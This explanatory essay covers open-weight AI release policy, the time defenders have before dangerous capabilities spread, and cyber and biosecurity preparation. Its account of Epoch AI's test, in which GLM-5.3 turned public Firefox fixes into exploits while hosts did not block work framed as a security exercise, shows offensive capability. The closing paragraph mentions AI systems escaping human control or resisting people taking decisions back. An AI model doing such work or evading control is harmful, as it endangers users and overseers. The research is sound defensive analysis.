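A single release by a developer outside the rules also weakens them for everyone else. Once GLM-5.3 was available, an American developer with an equally capable model could argue that publishing it would add almost no risk, and by the standard of marginal risk that would be a reasonable argument. Refusing permission would then mostly send users to the Chinese model. A testing system that covers only some countries can therefore enforce a limit only until a developer elsewhere exceeds it. This is less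 of a problem where nobody has yet published a dangerous model, and it seems that nobody has yet published one that could enable a beginner to produce a biological weapon.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal has some value even if no other country cooperates. If American companies regularly published good models that had passed independent tests, businesses would have less reason to choose a Chinese model that had not. Attackers would still choose whichever model helped them most.

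### Do the tests favour companies that are already ahead?

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of open models to protect itself from cheaper competition, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. They also argue that chip controls mainly help China's chip industry grow. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never asked for a ban and that he never sought protection from competition. The exemption for less capable models would also spare most start-ups and universities.

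An open model would be less likely than a closed one to pass the same test. A closed developer can respond to a bad result by adding filters, monitoring accounts or limiting access to vetted customers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3, yet approved organisations could use it. An open model has to be safe enough without those safeguards, so it might fail even with a much lower score. This difference in treatment follows from a real difference in risk, but it would still leave the most capable models with companies that keep their weights closed.

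That has a drawback even if the tests are run honestly. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If public institutes set the thresholds, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, the leading companies would at least not decide which of their competitors may publish.

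The safe harbour goes further, because it makes the leading companies give something up, and competition among hosts would keep the published models cheap. But it also allows the largest companies to cooperate more closely, and they would have a strong incentive to publish models just good enough to qualify but too weak to take customers from their paid services. Whoever enforced it would have to define "capable" and keep raising the standard as frontier models improved.

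## Can defenders prepare before new capabilities spread?

Tests and delays can give software maintainers, banks and hospitals time to protect themselves, but they can't keep a capability scarce forever, because some developer eventually publishes a model that has it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. An open-weight model of roughly similar ability followed in August. Between the two releases, the organisations with early access found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

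### Stop the spread or get ready for it

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responds to a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the same year. The three want to keep AI that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other malicious groups by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into AI systems.

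Toner breaks the usual argument for such a policy into five steps:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
2. This could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.
3. Enough people want to do these things that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and one success could be catastrophic.
5. The only remedy is to prevent widespread access to the models.

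Toner accepts the first four steps and rejects the fifth. A government that wants to limit who builds the best models can watch the few largest computing clusters. But a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

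Nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because enriched uranium is hard to get. Even so, they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also describes the nuclear approach as insufficient for models that run on users' own hardware.

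Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the day that ability is widely available. For defenders, the useful part starts when they learn what is coming:

preparation time = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Preparation works if defenders can put the necessary defences in place before a new capability spreads. Delaying open releases gives them more time by postponing the spread, and better forecasting lets them start earlier. Toner supports both.

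The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence to manage the rivalry between great powers, and don't expect nonproliferation to settle it. Toner values a delay before open models match closed ones, and thinks chip controls can help limit who trains frontier models. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they mean a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about whether to plan for keeping a capability scarce indefinitely. The falling costs support Toner's position on that point, but they don't show that the delay will be long enough for defenders to prepare. AISI and Epoch AI have measured lags of about four to seven months for hacking ability, while rebuilding the security of a country's infrastructure takes years.

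### Where to interrupt a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It argues that adaptation becomes more important as developers multiply, because the technology then gets harder to control and controls also block useful applications.

Their framework follows a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the beginning of the chain. Adaptation acts at three later points, which a cyberattack on a hospital and an engineered virus can illustrate:

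| Type of intervention | Purpose | Hospital | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use less likely | Police pursue gangs that extort hospitals | Governments punish attempts to make weapons |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing harm | Staff install security updates | DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders |
| Remedy | Limit the damage | Backups restore patient records | Vaccines and masks slow the outbreak |

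Moderate measures at each point can together prevent most of the damage. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, the expected damage falls by 95%. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but a hospital that neglects its updates may well neglect its backups too.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society assesses a risk, works out a response and puts it into practice. They see resilience as the ability to keep repeating this cycle. Speed matters because a defence built for this year's models may be inadequate for next year's.

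### The 143 days after Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The company withheld it from general release because of the hacking risk. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing similarly restricted access to a comparable model. Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners.

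| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access |
| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic reports the first results from Glasswing |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 28 August | 143 | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic's researchers publish their analysis of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 October | 205 | Epoch AI publishes its Firefox study |

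In the September report, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. According to Donweb's Spanish-language blog, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The two models performed comparably on this test, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading closed models on longer attacks.

Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK. The first downloadable one arrived in less than five months, sooner than defenders might have expected from that forecast. The forecast wasn't exactly wrong, since it was about when many developers would have such models, but defenders needed to know when the first downloadable one would arrive.

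For some tasks, defenders may have had almost no time to prepare before the capability spread. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had showcased in April. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than analysing one that someone has already found, and building an attack is harder still. The studies suggest that hacking ability consists of several skills, which can arrive at different times.

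It is also unclear how quickly attackers took advantage of GLM-5.3. According to Donweb's blog, Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects on 6 October that, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The next day, CrowdStrike reported that the attacker in South Korea had used GLM-5.3 for part of the work, though mostly another open model. That report made Lambert's observation out of date, but GLM-5.3 still had not caused the sudden wave of disasters that some people feared.

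### What early access fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of early access working as intended. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in total, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

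Most of the early figures across all the partners are for flaws found rather than fixed. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Progress there was much slower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November:

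| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Reported flaws with no known fix therefore tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if they received no new reports.

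The true position is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some of the reports may be mistaken, and many flaws are minor. But the count also leaves out most of what the models found. By November they had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, and about 94% of those were real. People can't keep up with the models' findings, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

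Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade outside maintainers to accept their changes. This suggests that money for maintainers might have helped open-source software more than access to a better model. Anthropic did arrange some help with bug reports through a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation.

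Project Glasswing's original partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers were not well represented, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. These requirements are a reasonable way to stop the model from leaking, but they favour organisations that already have good security.

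An open release reaches small teams that Glasswing missed, which was Z.ai's argument for GLM-5.3, but it gives them no time to prepare because attackers get the model on the same day. Closed developers could give small teams time to prepare by offering early access to many more defenders, but this would increase the risk of leaks.

Early access would also have done little for organisations that don't install the fixes they already have. Failing to install them was common among the South Korean financial firms that the regulator reviewed after the autumn's attacks.

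### When a fix gives the flaw away

Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so Mozilla's code changes become public before the updated browser reaches users. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details, but someone who studies the change may work out what was wrong. The time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers is called the patch gap.

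*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could use this gap. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the testers gave the model the browser, simple tools and only information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model then worked without help for up to 48 hours.

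To succeed, GLM-5.3 had to make a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords or take over online accounts. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists the six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and the model succeeded against all of them. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

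The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of this, but only once. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this should make future attacks of this kind harder.

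Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed.

Attackers used to take much longer to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. A company that installed updates monthly was often protected in time.

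Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, which may still be too slow. If a browser publishes fixes at a steady rate and ships each one in the next weekly update, an attacker who needs two days to turn a published fix into an attack would have enough time before the update for about 71% of fixes. An attacker who needs 12 hours would have enough time for 93%. Daily updates would stop the two-day attacker but leave half the fixes exposed to the 12-hour one. Not every fix reveals a useful flaw, and these figures assume that everyone installs updates immediately, which many people don't.

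Faster updates therefore have to be combined with keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This conflicts with how open-source projects normally work, which is to develop code in public. Keeping source code secret also protects software less than it used to. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open models can do the same.

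The study is sobering because Mozilla was one of the best-prepared defenders. It had used Mythos Preview since the spring and had fixed hundreds of flaws, but an open model still successfully attacked every version of Firefox tested. The early access presumably made Firefox harder to attack, but more repairs also give attackers more public changes to study.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is nevertheless optimistic about the long term. Attackers have traditionally had an advantage because they could spend months searching by hand for a single flaw that machines couldn't find. If machines can find all such flaws cheaply, defenders can remove them before release. Mozilla also reports that it has seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that the flaws are finite. This optimism is plausible for a well-funded browser, but less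 so for a hospital device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Epoch AI takes no position on whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Why biology needs a different kind of preparation

A software company can write one fix and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and a dose for each person. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally quick, were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That is more than twice the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Defenders also can't ask a model to list every possible dangerous virus and then vaccinate people against each one.

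Preparation in biology therefore has to work against threats that nobody has identified yet. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in the field, suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, factories that can expand production quickly, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring for new outbreaks. Almost none of this depends on access to a frontier model. A government could have started years ago, and an early look at a new model would mainly help it judge how urgent the work is.

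Biology has one advantage over software for defenders, because an attacker needs physical materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. It's also much quicker to introduce than a vaccine.

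But screening protects little until nearly every supplier does it, since a customer refused by one company can try another. It also depends on continued political support. Toner gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI, which included screening rules and was revoked by President Trump in January 2025.

The warning in biology also came earlier. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of that ability. The laboratory trial with novices that summer suggested the danger was less immediate than OpenAI's description made it sound. Governments have therefore had longer to prepare than software maintainers had in 2026. They also need more time, because they can't fix a failed defence with an update the following week.

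### When preparation fails

The time before new capabilities spread may be too short for defenders to prepare. Toner admits she doubts society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which share a base model, was nearly an example of this.

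Cost is another obstacle, even where a defence exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. A programme that halved the damage would be worth up to $5 billion a year to a government. Any one hospital or mask manufacturer would receive only a tiny part of that benefit, so none will pay for the programme. Free software has the same problem. Millions of companies may depend on a program whose maintainer has no budget for repairing it, and each can hope that another will pay.

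Defenders can do little to prepare for some harms. A woman can't protect herself in advance against someone who uses an open image model to make sexual pictures of her, and police or websites can act only after the pictures exist. Toner also excludes AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a milder case, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose control of them. A company can prepare for this by keeping staff who can take those decisions back. Such staff would not help much against a system that was actively trying to stop them, and in that case the only useful time to prepare is before anyone builds the system.
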